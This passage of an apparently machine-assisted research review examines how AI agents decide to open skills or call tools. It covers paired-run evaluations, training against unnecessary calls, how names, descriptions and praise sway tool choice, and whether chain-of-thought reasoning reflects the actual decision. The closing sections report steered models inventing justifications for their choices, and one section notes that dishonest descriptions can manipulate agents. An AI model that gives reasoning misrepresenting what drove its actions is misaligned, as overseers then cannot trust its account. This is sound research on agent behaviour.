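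| Cost | €0.50 | €0.50 |
| Net benefit of opening the skill | €4.70 | −€0.30 |

The skill's description matches both claims, but the agent should open it only for the Swiss one. If the company then rejects the train ticket claim because of a rule in the skill, the agent's choice was still right given the odds. A higher rejection cost can change the answer. At €100 per rejection, opening the skill for the train ticket claim would also be worthwhile, with an average net saving of €0.50.

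Opening a skill adds more processing than its length suggests, because the model processes the skill's text again on every later turn, as it does the list of skills. A 5,000-token skill opened at the start of a 40-turn run adds about 200,000 tokens of processing. *CARE-PO* (2026), which trains agents to make fewer low-value calls, makes the same point about tool results.

### Running the task both ways

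A single run can't show whether a skill helped, because it doesn't show what would have happened without the skill. *Towards Strategy-Level RSI for Skill-Augmented Agents* (Guo, Sui and colleagues, 2026) therefore compares two runs of each of 240 logic and medical calculation questions, one with a relevant skill in the context and one without.

| | Correct without the skill | Wrong without the skill |
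|---|---|---|
| Correct with the skill | 204 | 23 |
| Wrong with the skill | 7 | 6 |

The model answered 227 questions correctly with the skills, and it also answered 204 of those correctly without them. A log of only the 227 successes would hide this and make the skills look essential. The model got 23 questions right only with the skills and 7 right only without them, a net gain of 16 questions, or about 7 percentage points. Some of these differences are probably due to chance, since the model attempted each question only once with the skills and once without.

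Guo and colleagues then used these results to decide when to load a skill. For each new question, their software looked up the most similar past questions for that skill and loaded it only if it had helped more than it had hurt on them. On 160 new questions, the model got 81.9% right when the software never loaded a skill and 91.3% when the software used past results, loading a skill for only 26.3% of questions. A language model that made the same decision without past results loaded a skill for 98.8% of questions, but accuracy was no higher than with past results. Leaving the skill out for about three-quarters of questions therefore did not lower accuracy. However, these were single questions with the skill's text inserted by software, and the results may differ for long agent runs.

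A skill's author can do the same on a small scale by running a few typical tasks several times with the skill and several times without it. Testing how well the model does without the skill, as in the studies of tool need, is only half of this comparison.

### How skills do harm

The 125 failures that Dong and colleagues confirmed show how a skill can spoil a run:

| What went wrong | Cases |
|---|---|
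| The agent did something the task required in the wrong way | 46 |
| The agent left out something the task required | 36 |
| The agent saved or connected its work in the wrong place | 24 |
| The skill led to a faulty or mismatched software environment | 13 |
| The skill's procedure used up the agent's budget | 4 |
| The skill didn't apply to the task | 2 |

One task asked for net exports as a percentage of GDP. With the skill, the agent calculated a plain ratio, so every value was 100 times too small. The skill was on the right topic, as in nearly all of these failures, so checking skills for topic would have prevented very few of them.

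Only 38 of these 125 cases support leaving skills unused, because in those the agent passed with no skill at all. In the other 87, the successful run used a different skill, which shows that the agent had a bad skill but not that it should have used none.

Dong and colleagues also found 182 cases in which the agent passed but used more tokens and more time than in a comparison run, including more than twice as much of at least one. In 128 of these cases, the comparison run had no skill. The main cause was usually extra work that the skill made the agent do (114 cases), especially repeated testing and checking after it had finished the main job (67 cases). The length of the skill's own text was the main cause in only 43 cases. Extra checking may still be worthwhile where an undetected error would do serious harm.

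*SkVM* (Chen, Xia and colleagues, 2026) found that, across eight models, adding skills lowered scores on 15% of tasks and left them unchanged on another 17%, not counting tasks where the score was already perfect. Scores fell on 7% of tasks for Claude Opus 4.6 and 25% for the much smaller Qwen3-30B. Some of those drops may be due to chance, since each score averages only five versions of a task.

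A skill that helps one model can harm another. One skill for making slides recommends PptxGenJS, a JavaScript library. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash scored 100 with the skill. Devstral Small, a weaker model, mistook the library for a command-line program and kept running commands that didn't work. Without the skill, it chose a Python library and scored 95. Chen, Xia and colleagues built a system that rewrites each skill to suit the model and harness. With the rewritten skills, completion rates fell on only 4.5% of tasks, so part of the harm can be avoided without leaving the skill unused.

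### Excess use of tools

Agents also call tools they don't need. Zeng and colleagues gave models 1,319 grade-school maths problems, with and without a Python interpreter. They counted a problem as easy for a model if the model solved it in at least four of eight attempts without the tool. Across six frontier models of the time, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, average accuracy with the tool fell from 93.2% to 86.4% on easy problems and rose from 16.4% to 46.0% on hard ones. But the models called the tool almost as often on easy problems (0.53 times per problem) as on hard ones (0.58).

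Both changes are probably exaggerated. The researchers used the same eight attempts to sort the problems and to calculate the scores without the tool. A problem that a model got right by luck would count as easy, and the model would tend to do worse on it in new attempts, with or without a tool. The average for hard problems also includes an implausible result. Without the tool, 959 problems counted as hard for Claude Haiku 4.5 but only 45 for Qwen3-8B, which suggests that the test misread some of Claude's answers.

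A further test largely avoids the problem of luck by estimating each model's ability from 1,024 attempts per question. Qwen3-8B did worse with the tool on questions it got right more than about 80% of the time without the tool, so at least some of the harm seems real.

Models also call tools that have nothing to do with the request. Part of the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, a standard test of tool use, offers only irrelevant tools, so the right choice is to call none. The best models correctly called none in an average of 80.2% of these cases, compared with 62.5% for open-source models.

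One of the two causes Zeng and colleagues propose is that models misjudge what they know. Qwen3-8B averaged 2.2 tool calls per question on questions it got right more than 90% of the time without the tool, yet it often made no call on questions it nearly always got wrong without it.

The other is training that rewards only a correct final answer. If the reward doesn't penalise calls, C is zero, and even a tiny gain in accuracy justifies a call. During training with this kind of reward, Qwen2.5-7B went from 2.2 to 6.8 calls per problem. The researchers then subtracted 0.05 from the reward for a correct answer for each call the model had made. Across three maths tests, the model trained with this penalty made 1.7 calls per problem instead of 5.1, and its accuracy was only 1.1 points lower.

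The evidence about rewards is stronger, because the researchers changed the reward and the number of calls fell. Missing calls on hard questions are better evidence that a model wrongly predicts what it can answer without the tool than frequent calls on easy questions. The frequent calls don't show this, since a model that predicted perfectly might still call the tool whenever calls weren't penalised. All of this evidence comes from one tool and one subject, so it may not apply to web search or skills.

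Wu and colleagues found that models sometimes searched the web when they didn't need to and sometimes failed to search when they should have. They asked seven models to describe 500 subjects taken from real chat logs. The best possible score comes from picking the better of two answers to each request, one with a search and one without.

| Model | Never searches | Always searches | Decides for itself | Best possible |
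|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.61 | 0.76 | 0.72 | 0.81 |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 0.70 | 0.83 | 0.70 | 0.88 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.85 | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.94 |

Mistral never searched when it had the choice, and it scored 13 points lower than when it always searched. GPT-OSS-120B searched for only 30% of requests, which was also too few. But always searching made GPT-OSS-120B's answers less factual on 32% of the requests it already handled well. For GPT-5.5, the gains and losses from searching nearly cancelled out. The best possible scores are somewhat too high as a target, because they come from choosing the better of two answers afterwards, and an answer can be better partly by luck.

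### Training a model to open or skip

In *Skill or Skip?*, Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026) trained models to judge when a relevant skill is worth using. They began with 513 pairs of runs, each pair consisting of one run with skills available and one without. Skills improved the outcome in 13.5% of pairs, worsened it in 8.4% and had no clear effect in 78.2%. The descriptions of harmful skills matched the task about as closely as those of helpful ones, so matching descriptions to requests more accurately wouldn't have separated the two groups.

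In one harmful case, the user asked the agent to buy shares at a limit of $150. A skill for placing stock orders led it to look up the current price, $227.16, and use that instead. The order failed because the account didn't have enough money.

The training method, SelSkill, uses pairs of examples in which one is better than the other, and it builds these pairs at two levels. At the level of the whole task, the model makes ten attempts, and the researchers pair successful attempts with failed ones. These pairs don't show whether a particular skill call helped, because an agent can succeed in spite of a bad call. For example, one agent in a simulated household only had to put a tomato on a microwave, but it repeatedly called a skill for heating objects and took 18 steps instead of about 6.

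To judge a single decision, the researchers go back to points in a run where the model was most uncertain about its next token. From each point, they make the model open a skill in one continuation and skip it in another, then let both run to the end. They prefer a success to a failure and, if both succeed, the one with fewer steps. If both fail, they discard the pair. Because the two continuations share everything up to the choice, comparing them gives much better evidence about that choice than comparing two separate runs would.

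The researchers then adjust the model with direct preference optimisation, a standard method for learning from such pairs. For each pair, it reduces this quantity:

loss = −log σ(β × [r(better) − r(worse)])

Here r is the logarithm of the ratio of an example's probability under the model being trained to its probability under the starting model. σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β is a fixed scale. The loss falls as the better example becomes more likely relative to the worse one. For the single decisions, only the model's next three turns count toward the loss, so training focuses on the choice and its immediate consequences.

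These are the results for Qwen3-8B on ALFWorld, the simulated household:

| Set-up | Tasks completed | Skill calls per task |
|---|---|---|
| No skills | 78.9% | 0 |
| Full text of every skill in the prompt | 71.9% | not applicable |
| Skills available | 75.8% | 2.55 |
| Skills available, with a warning against unnecessary calls | 71.9% | 1.41 |
| Skills available, with an explicit option to skip | 70.3% | 2.34 |
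| Skills available, after SelSkill training | 86.7% | 0.44 |

The trained model did better than both the model without skills and the model with every skill always in view. The percentages imply a test of 128 tasks, so its lead over the model without skills is ten tasks. Chance could account for part of that lead. Two other Qwen models improved in the same way, which makes the result more convincing.

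SelSkill training can raise or lower a model's skill use, depending on the task. On multi-turn tasks from the Berkeley test, Qwen3-14B completed 14.1% without skills, 18.5% with them and 24.2% after training, while its skill calls rose from 0.73 to 1.01 per task. On factual questions with skills it had never seen, the trained model looked up well-known subjects 57% of the time instead of 78%. The drop was smaller for obscure subjects, from 94% to 87%. The model's accuracy rose by about two points.

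Some of the gain may come from the model getting better at the tasks themselves, since the training pairs also reward good work that has nothing to do with skills. But after one round of training, Qwen3-8B reached 75.0% with pairs of whole attempts alone and 82.8% with single-decision pairs as well, so the single-decision pairs evidently help.

### The trade-off in raising use

Adding "you must use the skill" to a prompt makes an agent call skills more often without improving its judgement about when to use them. In the 513 pairs, having skills available gained 13.5 points where they helped and lost 8.4 where they did harm, a net gain of 5.1. An agent that used skills only where they helped would have gained the full 13.5 points. For one model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, skills harmed 12.9% of runs and helped 4.0%, so using them more often would probably have made its results worse.

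Pushing an agent to use a skill can still be right when the skill contains something essential. In the invented expenses example, opening the skill gains €4.70 on a Swiss claim and loses €0.30 on a train ticket, so a rule to open it for every claim would produce a net gain unless there were more than about 15 train tickets for each Swiss claim. The case for such a rule is much weaker with a general skill on writing clear documents, because opening it would rarely change the outcome.

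Sun and colleagues found that prompts discouraging tool use cut calls even on hard tasks, where the models needed the tools. *Learning When Not to Act* (2026) instead penalises tool use during training, mainly on questions that the model can answer without tools. *SkillBrowser* (2026) needs no training, and has the agent decide whether it needs any skill before it searches for one.

Agent Skills describes a tendency for agents to consult skills only for tasks they can't handle alone. This saves tokens on simple requests, but it depends on the model's estimate of its own ability, and that estimate is often poor. It also works badly when a skill contains rules the model couldn't know, such as which exchange rate the company accepts.

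Agent Skills advises skill authors to make descriptions "pushy" by listing the situations in which the skill applies, including those where the user doesn't name the subject. It also warns that an overly broad description will trigger the skill when it shouldn't, and suggests testing for this. For the expenses skill, the description should probably mention that the company rejects claims that use the wrong exchange rate, because that is the risk of not opening the skill.

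## How far do names and descriptions decide the choice?

When several tools could do the same job, a model often picks one far more than the others, and small changes to the tools' text can shift most of its choices to a different tool. Descriptions and parameter names usually matter more than tool names. If the text doesn't distinguish the tools, the model often chooses by their position in the list. There is much less evidence about how wording affects the choice of skills, where the agent can also decide not to open any.

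### Five tools for the same job

For *BiasBusters*, Blankenstein, Yu and colleagues (2025) took tools from RapidAPI, a marketplace for online services. Starting from general tasks such as weather forecasting, they used software to find tools with similar descriptions and had GPT-4 remove any that couldn't do the same task. They then checked the results by hand, which left ten groups of five tools. GPT-4 wrote 100 requests per group that all five tools could answer. Each model was given every request five times, with the list rotated so that each tool came first once.

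The researchers measured bias by comparing the model's choices with an even split:

δ_API = ½ × Σ |P_i − 1/K|

K is the number of tools and P_i is the share of choices that went to tool i. The result is the fraction of choices that would have to go to a different tool to make the split even. With five tools, it is 0 for an even split and 0.8 if the model always picks the same tool. Position bias, δ_pos, applies the same formula to places in the list instead of tools, so a model that always picks the first of five tools has a position bias of 0.8.

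| Model | Bias towards particular tools | Position bias |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.370 | 0.325 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.365 | 0.306 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.331 | 0.423 |
| Qwen3 235B | 0.330 | 0.168 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.320 | 0.336 |
| ToolLLaMA | 0.277 | 0.391 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp | 0.249 | 0.504 |

A model would score 0.37 if it chose one tool 57% of the time and split the remaining choices equally among the other four. The researchers also average the two scores, which gives between 0.25 and 0.38. These moderate-looking averages can reflect a strong bias, because a model that always picked the same tool would average only 0.4, and so would one that always picked the first in the list.

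For geocoding, which turns addresses into coordinates, every model strongly favoured a single provider, and some tools got up to ten times as many calls as others. Choices were more even for identifying the language of a text. All the models except GPT-3.5 Turbo and ToolLLaMA, five of the seven, tended to prefer the same providers. Where a model had a strong favourite, position usually mattered little.

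Some of these preferences may be reasonable. The researchers grouped the tools by their documentation, and tools described as providing the same service can differ in how easy they are to call.

### Scrambling and swapping descriptions

Blankenstein and colleagues tested which text the models relied on by replacing parts of it with random characters and measuring how far the split between tools moved, again on a scale where 0 means no change. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, the split moved by 0.45 when they randomised the descriptions of the tools and their parameters, by 0.42 when they randomised only the favourite tool's description, and by 0.34 when they swapped the descriptions of the most and least popular tools. Changing only the names had smaller and less predictable effects, and changing only the parameters' descriptions had the smallest. GPT-3.5 Turbo was less sensitive overall, but it also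 responded more to descriptions than to names.

Swapping the descriptions of two tools reversed the tools' popularity in one group but made almost no difference in another. Randomising nearly all the text made both models more biased, so part of their preference doesn't depend on what the descriptions mean.

Some of a model's preference for a tool may come from training. Researchers trained Qwen3-8B further on about 3.5 million tokens of text that repeatedly mentioned one language-identification tool. The model then chose that tool 12.8% of the time, up from 0.6% but still below the 20% that an even split would give.

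Of the seven features tested, how closely a tool's description matched the requests best predicted how often each model picked it from the 50 tools. The correlation was moderate for Qwen3 (0.41) and Gemini (0.33), but could easily be chance for GPT-4.1 mini (0.11). All seven features together explained less than 40% of the variation for any model.

### What a parameter's name suggests

Tools with the same name often take different inputs. In *Which Metadata Matters for LLM Tool Selection in MCP?*, Li, Qiao and Gao (2026) analysed an existing collection of tools published for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting models to tools. They found 78 different sets of parameters among 169 tools named send_email.

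They then tested five newer models on five tasks, such as sending an email or placing an order. The tools in each list differed in only one respect. To separate the effect of that difference from the effect of position, the researchers fitted this model to the choices:

P(tool i) = exp(βx_i + γ_i) / Σ_j exp(βx_j + γ_j)

Here x_i is 1 if tool i has one version of the feature and 0 if it has the other, β is the effect of the feature, and γ_i is the effect of being in position i. If position made no difference, the odds of picking one version over the other would be e^β to 1. The table shows how often β was distinguishable from zero across combinations of model and task, in lists of three tools. It leaves out a few combinations for which the method gave no usable number.

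| What differed between the tools | Combinations with a clear effect |
|---|---|
| Parameters | 23 of 28 |
| Description | 21 of 30 |
| Server name | 19 of 29 |
| Tool name | 6 of 29 |

The parameter effects were also much larger. Among the clear effects, the median β was 3.82 (odds of about 46 to 1) for parameters and 1.48 (about 4 to 1) for the name of the server that provides the tool. Whenever the description had a clear effect, the models preferred the one that also explained the parameters or the results.

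Parameter names can affect which tool a model picks. In an example with two email tools, one tool's recipient field was named "to". The models picked the other tool in only 1% to 10% of trials when its field was named "recipient_id", but in 35% to 51% when it was named "receiver". The requests gave email addresses, and "recipient_id" probably suggests that the tool needs some other identifier. Adding the same explanation of the field to both tools removed the disadvantage.

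The models also preferred tools with separate fields for a code repository's owner and name over tools with one combined field. This preference weakened in all five models when the request gave the owner and name as a single path, and Qwen3.7-Plus switched to preferring the combined field. The models therefore seem to check whether the information in the request fits a tool's inputs before they choose.

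These results don't necessarily contradict *BiasBusters*, where parameters had the least influence. *BiasBusters* randomised the parameters' descriptions, whereas Li and colleagues changed the parameters' names and structure. The two studies also tested different models. Li and colleagues turned off written reasoning where they could, so their results may not hold for agents that reason before each call.

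### First in the list

Position affects the choice most when the text gives the model little basis for choosing. Li and colleagues gave five models two order-placing tools that differed only in a server or tool name, and every model picked the first tool in 92% to 100% of trials. In *Advertising to Agents*, Wang (2026) gave two small OpenAI models, GPT-5.4 nano and GPT-5.4 mini, pairs of identical listings. Each model picked the first tool about 86% of the time, or about 72 percentage points more often than the second.

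Claude Sonnet 4.6's position bias changed direction between two tests. In the order-placing test, it picked the first tool every time when only the names or descriptions differed. In an exploratory test by Wang with two neutral descriptions, it picked the first only 21% of the time. The tests used different tasks and settings, so a position bias measured in one agent may not hold in another.

A clear need can outweigh the order in which tools are listed. When a request required copying a third person on an email and only one tool had a field for this, all five models in Li and colleagues' test picked that tool in every valid trial, even when it was listed second. But when the same tool also had the misleading "recipient_id" field, three of the models picked it in only 53% to 67% of trials.

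### Praise in descriptions

Faghih and colleagues tested the effect of wording alone in an earlier experiment, *Tool Preferences in Agentic LLMs Are Unreliable* (2025). Wang reports that when they combined several edits to a tool's description, including assertive cues, usage examples and claims about maintenance, GPT-4.1 and Qwen2.5-7B used the tool more than ten times as often. Wang repeated two of these edits on the two newer OpenAI models, and both again raised the tool's share.

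Wang's main study separates praise from useful information. The two descriptions in each pair had the same core sentence, and neutral filler kept their lengths similar. Wang then added either praise, such as "A world-class weather forecast tool", or a checkable fact, such as the forecast's resolution. The table shows how many percentage points each addition gained.

| Added to the description | GPT-5.4 nano | GPT-5.4 mini |
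|---|---|---|
| Superlative | +31 | +39 |
| Claim of popularity | +18 | +16 |
| Endorsement by unnamed experts | +7 | +24 |
| Promise of satisfied users | +6 | +4 |
| All four kinds of praise | +44 | +43 |
| Checkable fact | +28 | +40 |

A checkable fact had about as much effect as a single superlative. Wang held back three kinds of task until the analysis was fixed. On these, the four kinds of praise together still added 35 points for nano and 31 for mini, though mini was run on only two of the three. No single kind of praise had a clear effect on these tasks, but the test could have missed fairly large effects. The results are provisional because independent raters have not yet checked that the praise contains no factual claims.

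In *BiasBusters*, by contrast, the number of promotional words in a description barely predicted a tool's popularity. Its 50 real tools differed in many other ways, which could easily hide an effect of praise, whereas Wang's pairs differed only in praise.

Praise can also lead a model to choose a tool that can't do the job. In one task, the agent had to email 120 people, and the praised tool could reach only three at a time. Across four kinds of task with a numerical limit like this, nano chose the inadequate tool 16% of the time without praise and 51% with it. Praise never led either model to choose a tool for the wrong region or language. Comparing numbers may be harder for the models than noticing a mismatched place name, especially when the units differ. When a task involved a 300 MB file and the tools' limits were 5 MB and 2 GB, nano chose the 5 MB tool 50% of the time without praise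 and 80% with it.

Someone can also write a dishonest description to get an agent to choose their skill or tool, which makes descriptions a security concern as well as a matter of fair competition.

### The quality of published descriptions

Many of the tools that models choose from are poorly described. *Model Context Protocol (MCP) Tool Descriptions Are Smelly!* (Hasan, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined 856 tools on 103 MCP servers and found at least one defect in 97.1% of the descriptions. According to a summary by MCP Playground Online, 56% didn't state the tool's purpose clearly, and fuller descriptions raised task success by a median of 5.85 percentage points. Longer descriptions also take more processing, so more detail isn't always an improvement.

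A larger survey, *From Docs to Descriptions* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026), covered 10,831 MCP servers. About 73% had repeated tool names, often generic ones such as read_file. The survey also found 3,449 cases in which the description gave the wrong meaning for a parameter and 3,093 in which it left out what the tool would return.

They then varied the quality of descriptions for ten kinds of server and had GPT-4o mini choose. Saying clearly what a tool does and when to use it raised its selection rate from 6.2% to 17.8%. Accuracy raised the rate from 7.1% to 15.9% and completeness from 8.4% to 14.3%, while conciseness made little difference. A clear statement of purpose helped most when the request was short. With detailed requests, information about parameters and results mattered more.

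*From Docs to Descriptions* also tested ten groups of five real servers with similar functions, rewriting one server's description in each group. GPT-4o mini picked the rewritten server 72% of the time. The paper compares this with the 20% that each server would get from an even split. But *BiasBusters* shows that choices are rarely even, and the model may already have favoured some of the servers before their descriptions were rewritten. Each server's share before the rewrite would have been a better baseline. The test also covered only one older model, so 72% is a poor guide to what a rewrite would achieve today.

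### Reducing the bias

Taking the final decision away from the model can make the choice fairer. Blankenstein and colleagues had a smaller model, Qwen3-14B, list the tools that could handle a request, and then software picked one at random. The average of the two bias scores fell from 0.380 to 0.094.

In a separate check with eight candidate tools per request, 99.6% of the tools Qwen3-14B listed were suitable, but it listed only 88.6% of all the suitable ones. Choosing at random also ignores differences in speed, price and quality. The method would work less well for skills, because two expense skills may contain different rules, and only one set may apply to the employee's company.

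Another approach is to change what the model reads. When Wang's tool descriptions used ordinary prose with praise, nano picked the adequate tool in 49% of trials. Removing the praise raised this to 84%, and also presenting the tools' limits as separate fields raised it to 88%, so the fields helped mainly by keeping the praise out. In exploratory tests, a "Sponsored" label reduced the effect of sales language by 26 to 34 points in four of five models. A warning in the system prompt had a clear effect on only one, Claude Sonnet 4.6.

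### Writing a description that opens a skill

With skills, the agent usually has to choose between opening one and doing the task without it. Anthropic has said that Claude tends to "undertrigger" skills, or not open them when they would help, and advises skill authors to make their descriptions slightly "pushy". The counts from Claude Code support this claim, since the agent often ignored a suitable skill.

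A pushier version of the expenses skill's description might look like this:

```yaml
# Before
description: Prepare staff expense claims from receipts under the company's categories, limits and approval rules. Use when someone wants to be paid back for travel, meals or equipment.
```

# After
description: Prepare staff expense claims. Use this skill whenever an employee wants to be paid back or asks what the company owes them for a trip, a meal or equipment, even if they don't mention "expenses" or "receipts". The company rejects claims that use the wrong exchange rate, and only this skill gives the accepted one. Don't use it for customer invoices or department budgets.
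```

The second version describes the employee's question about Zurich almost exactly. It also gives the model a reason to open the skill even when it would otherwise try to prepare the claim without help. The last sentence rules out requests that involve money but need something else.

Agent Skills recommends phrasing the description as an instruction to the agent ("Use this skill when...") and describing what the user wants to achieve, not how the skill works. If the agent fails to use the skill for a relevant request, Agent Skills recommends adding the general idea behind the request instead of copying its words, because a description that collects keywords from past failures may work only for those requests. As an example, it expands "Process CSV files" into a paragraph about spreadsheets, charts and messy data, but it gives no figures for how often agents use the skill with either version.

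Anthropic's *Improving skill-creator* reports a small test of revised descriptions. The skill-creator tool compares a skill's description with sample requests and suggests edits. Anthropic used it on six of its public skills for creating documents, and triggering improved for five.

The report doesn't give the rates, the number of runs or the model. If the edits had no effect and each skill was equally likely to score higher or lower by chance, at least five of the six would improve about 11% of the time (7/64). Anthropic doesn't say whether it scored the new descriptions on fresh requests. If it reused the requests that had guided the edits, the results would overstate how well the descriptions work on new ones.

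*From Docs to Descriptions* argues that its findings on tools apply directly to skills, since in both cases the model chooses from short descriptions. This is plausible for an agent deciding between two similar skills, but the paper didn't test skills. When choosing skills was a separate task, GLM-5 could name many from their descriptions that it didn't open while working, so poor wording isn't the only problem. Rewriting a description can help the model recognise that a skill is relevant, and a stronger instruction may also prompt the model to open it. A rewrite probably can't remove the whole gap between the two settings.

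### Why stronger wording has limits

A pushy description tends to make the agent open the skill more often for every kind of request, including those the skill doesn't suit. Most requests don't suit any given skill, so a small rise in the rate of unnecessary openings can outweigh a large rise in the rate of useful ones. For example, if a hypothetical agent gets 1,000 requests and 20 are about expenses, it could open an expenses skill unnecessarily for any of the other 980.

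| | Original description | Pushy description |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger rate on expense requests | 50% | 90% |
| Trigger rate on other requests | 1% | 5% |
| Useful openings | 10 | 18 |
| Unnecessary openings | about 10 | 49 |

With the pushy version, the agent opens the skill eight more times when it is needed and about 39 more times when it isn't. That may still be worthwhile for a skill that prevents rejected claims. But if the employee has 30 skills and each opens on 5% of requests that don't need it, the agent will open on average 1.5 unnecessary skills per request. Anthropic says that precise descriptions become critical as the number of skills grows.

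Stronger wording also loses its advantage when competitors adopt it. Wang models this as a game between two tool providers. For GPT-5.4 nano, the four kinds of praise together multiplied a tool's odds of selection by about 23. If two tools would otherwise be chosen equally often and only one uses all four kinds, it gets 23/(23 + 1), or about 96%, of the calls. If both do, each gets 50%.

Adding praise raises a provider's share of calls from 50% to 96% if its rival has none, and from 4% to 50% if its rival already uses it. Both providers therefore have a reason to add praise whatever the other does, but if both add it, each gets half the calls, the same as if neither had. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side's best choice leaves both worse off, here by the effort of writing the praise.

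In Wang's study, models had to call exactly one tool, so one provider could gain calls only if the other lost them. An agent can open several skills or none. If every skill's description said "always use this skill", the agent might open too many, or the phrase might stop working because it no longer distinguished one skill from another. None of these studies tested this, though the experiment that hid irrelevant skills' descriptions suggests that such text can hinder an agent.

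When every author writes forcefully, specific information should lose less of its effect than forceful wording does. For the Zurich claim, the sentence about exchange rates gives the model a better reason to open the expenses skill than forceful wording can give it to open a calendar skill. In the email test, the models consistently picked the only tool that could send a copy, and praise never led GPT-5.4 nano or mini to a tool for the wrong region. But in one of Wang's exploratory tests, Claude Sonnet 4.6 picked a praised tool with the wrong coverage in 18% of trials.

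## Does the reasoning written before a choice explain the choice?

The reasoning an agent writes before it calls or declines a tool only partly explains the choice. It can influence the choice, unlike an explanation that a user asks for afterwards. But researchers can often predict the choice before the model has written any reasoning, and when they push a model towards a different choice, it often writes a justification for that one instead. The reasoning's influence seems to depend on how much working out the task requires.

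Suppose the expenses agent writes, "This is a simple claim, so I can prepare it directly," and never opens the skill. That sentence may have led the agent to skip the skill, or the agent may have been very likely to skip it whatever it wrote. The log looks the same in both cases. Agents also don't always follow their written reasoning, and sometimes plan to open a skill but then don't.

### Predicting a call before the reasoning begins

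*Therefore I am. I Think* tests how early a tool call becomes predictable in two reasoning models with public weights, Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B. It uses two sets of requests. The first is When2Call, a benchmark of about 4,000 examples in which the right response may be to call a tool (about 57% of cases), answer directly, ask for missing information or say that the tools can't help. The second combines two parts of the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, one with requests that a tool can handle and one where no tool is relevant.

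The researchers recorded the models' activations at nine points, from just before the first reasoning token to the first token after the reasoning. They trained linear probes at each point to predict whether the model would call a tool. They scored the probes by AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). This is the probability that a probe gives a higher score to a randomly chosen request that led to a tool call than to a randomly chosen one that didn't. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

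The best probes predicted the choice before any reasoning, scoring above 0.9 in all four combinations of model and test and above 0.95 in three. The score dropped about 5% of the way into the reasoning, then rose to almost 1 by the end. The early and late probes predicted the same choice for more than 80% of requests. For the rest, either the early probe was wrong or the reasoning changed the outcome.

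### Pushing the model towards another choice

The researchers then used steering to test whether the early signal affects the choice. To get the steering direction, they took the average activations before reasoning on requests that led to a call and subtracted the average on requests that didn't. For each model and test, they steered towards a call on 100 requests where the model had originally made none, and away from a call on 100 where it had made one. The table shows how often the choice changed at the strongest setting.

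| Model and test | Calls stopped | Calls added |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, When2Call | 49% | 62% |
| Qwen3-4B, Berkeley | 26% | 53% |
| GLM-Z1-9B, When2Call | 11% | 21% |
| GLM-Z1-9B, Berkeley | 58% | 79% |

Steering with a direction of similar size from an unrelated true-or-false task changed no choices, so the effect doesn't come from disturbing the model in general. But steering left many choices unchanged, especially GLM's on When2Call, where tripling the steering strength barely changed the share of calls it stopped.

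In one example, a user asks Qwen3-4B to "play baby Shark", and the only available tool sets the volume. Without steering, the model reasons that it has no way to play audio and tells the user so. With steering, the model starts with similar reasoning, noting that the tool adjusts the volume while the user wants music. It then reasons that because the user wants to play the song and the function is set_volume, the correct action is to set the volume to 100, and it makes that call.

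The push caused the call, but the reasoning attributes the call to an interpretation of the request. Someone who relied on the reasoning would get the cause wrong, although they could still see the mistake because the faulty step is written out.

Steering can also cause the kind of omission users complain about. Asked for a unisex salon in Pleasanton, Qwen3-4B normally calls a search tool after a few sentences. When the researchers steered it away from calling, it wrote nearly three times as much, described the lack of a named state as a problem, and asked for more details instead. A reader would probably think the model was being careful about missing information.

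Two other models, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, classified how steering had changed the reasoning. These are the totals for changed choices on which both judges picked the same category:

| Main change in the reasoning | Calls added | Calls stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Invented facts, default values or user wishes | 108 | 4 |
| Noted an obstacle and dismissed it | 48 | 0 |
| Hedged or re-evaluated much more | 0 | 29 |
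| Wavered between actions | 4 | 32 |
| Argued smoothly for the new action | 1 | 23 |
| Total | 161 | 88 |

The finding that models invent support for a choice therefore comes almost entirely from cases where steering added a tool call. To call a tool that doesn't fit, a model usually has to supply a missing value or ignore a mismatch, but it can skip a tool by raising a doubt. The judges also knew which response the researchers had steered. They didn't classify mistakes made without steering for comparison, and an unsteered model that calls the wrong tool may give equally poor reasons.

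### What an early prediction leaves open

Even a perfect early prediction wouldn't show that the model had already decided. As with the probes for tool need, the prediction may rely on features of the request, in this case features that make a tool call likely once the model has reasoned about the request.

Changing one word in a request can change whether a model calls a tool. In *How Do Agentic LLMs Decide to Call Tools?*, researchers turned off Qwen3-8B's written reasoning and gave it pairs of coding requests that differed in one verb, such as "write" or "discuss". On test tasks, the average probability of a call was 0.85 for neutrally worded requests, but verbs like "discuss" cut it to 0.004. The researchers kept only pairs in which the verb changed the choice, so a program that checked only the verb would predict every call in them. A probe could also rely on the verb alone, in which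 case its score would not show when the model decides.

*Therefore I am. I Think* does not compare its probes with a classifier that sees only the text of the prompt, which would show how much clues in the prompt contribute to the scores. For example, some When2Call prompts list no tools. If this were true of 40% of the requests without a call (an invented figure), a probe that detected only the empty list would have an AUROC of 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.7. The actual scores were much higher, but prompts may contain many other clues.

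The early signal may also be an assessment of the task that the model then uses in its reasoning. Sun and colleagues trained probes to predict whether a task needs a tool, and these also worked before the model had written anything.

A model can also change an answer that is readable early. Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, studied five models that were not specially trained to reason. They used four kinds of yes-or-no question, one of which asked whether a sentence contains an anachronism, such as an iPhone at the battle of Iwo Jima. They probed each model just before its reasoning. They also took 50 correct answers per model and task, replaced the reasoning with an ellipsis or a subtly altered version that pointed to the wrong answer, and checked whether the model's answer changed. The ranges cover the five models.

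| Task | AUROC before reasoning | Answers changed, reasoning removed | Answers changed, reasoning falsified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anachronisms | 0.988–1.000 | 2–14% | 52–78% |
| Acceptable social behaviour | 0.993–0.998 | 0–2% | 10–38% |
| Plausible statements about sport | 0.808–0.961 | 10–52% | 16–54% |
| Logic puzzles | 0.688–0.878 | 0–20% | 18–40% |

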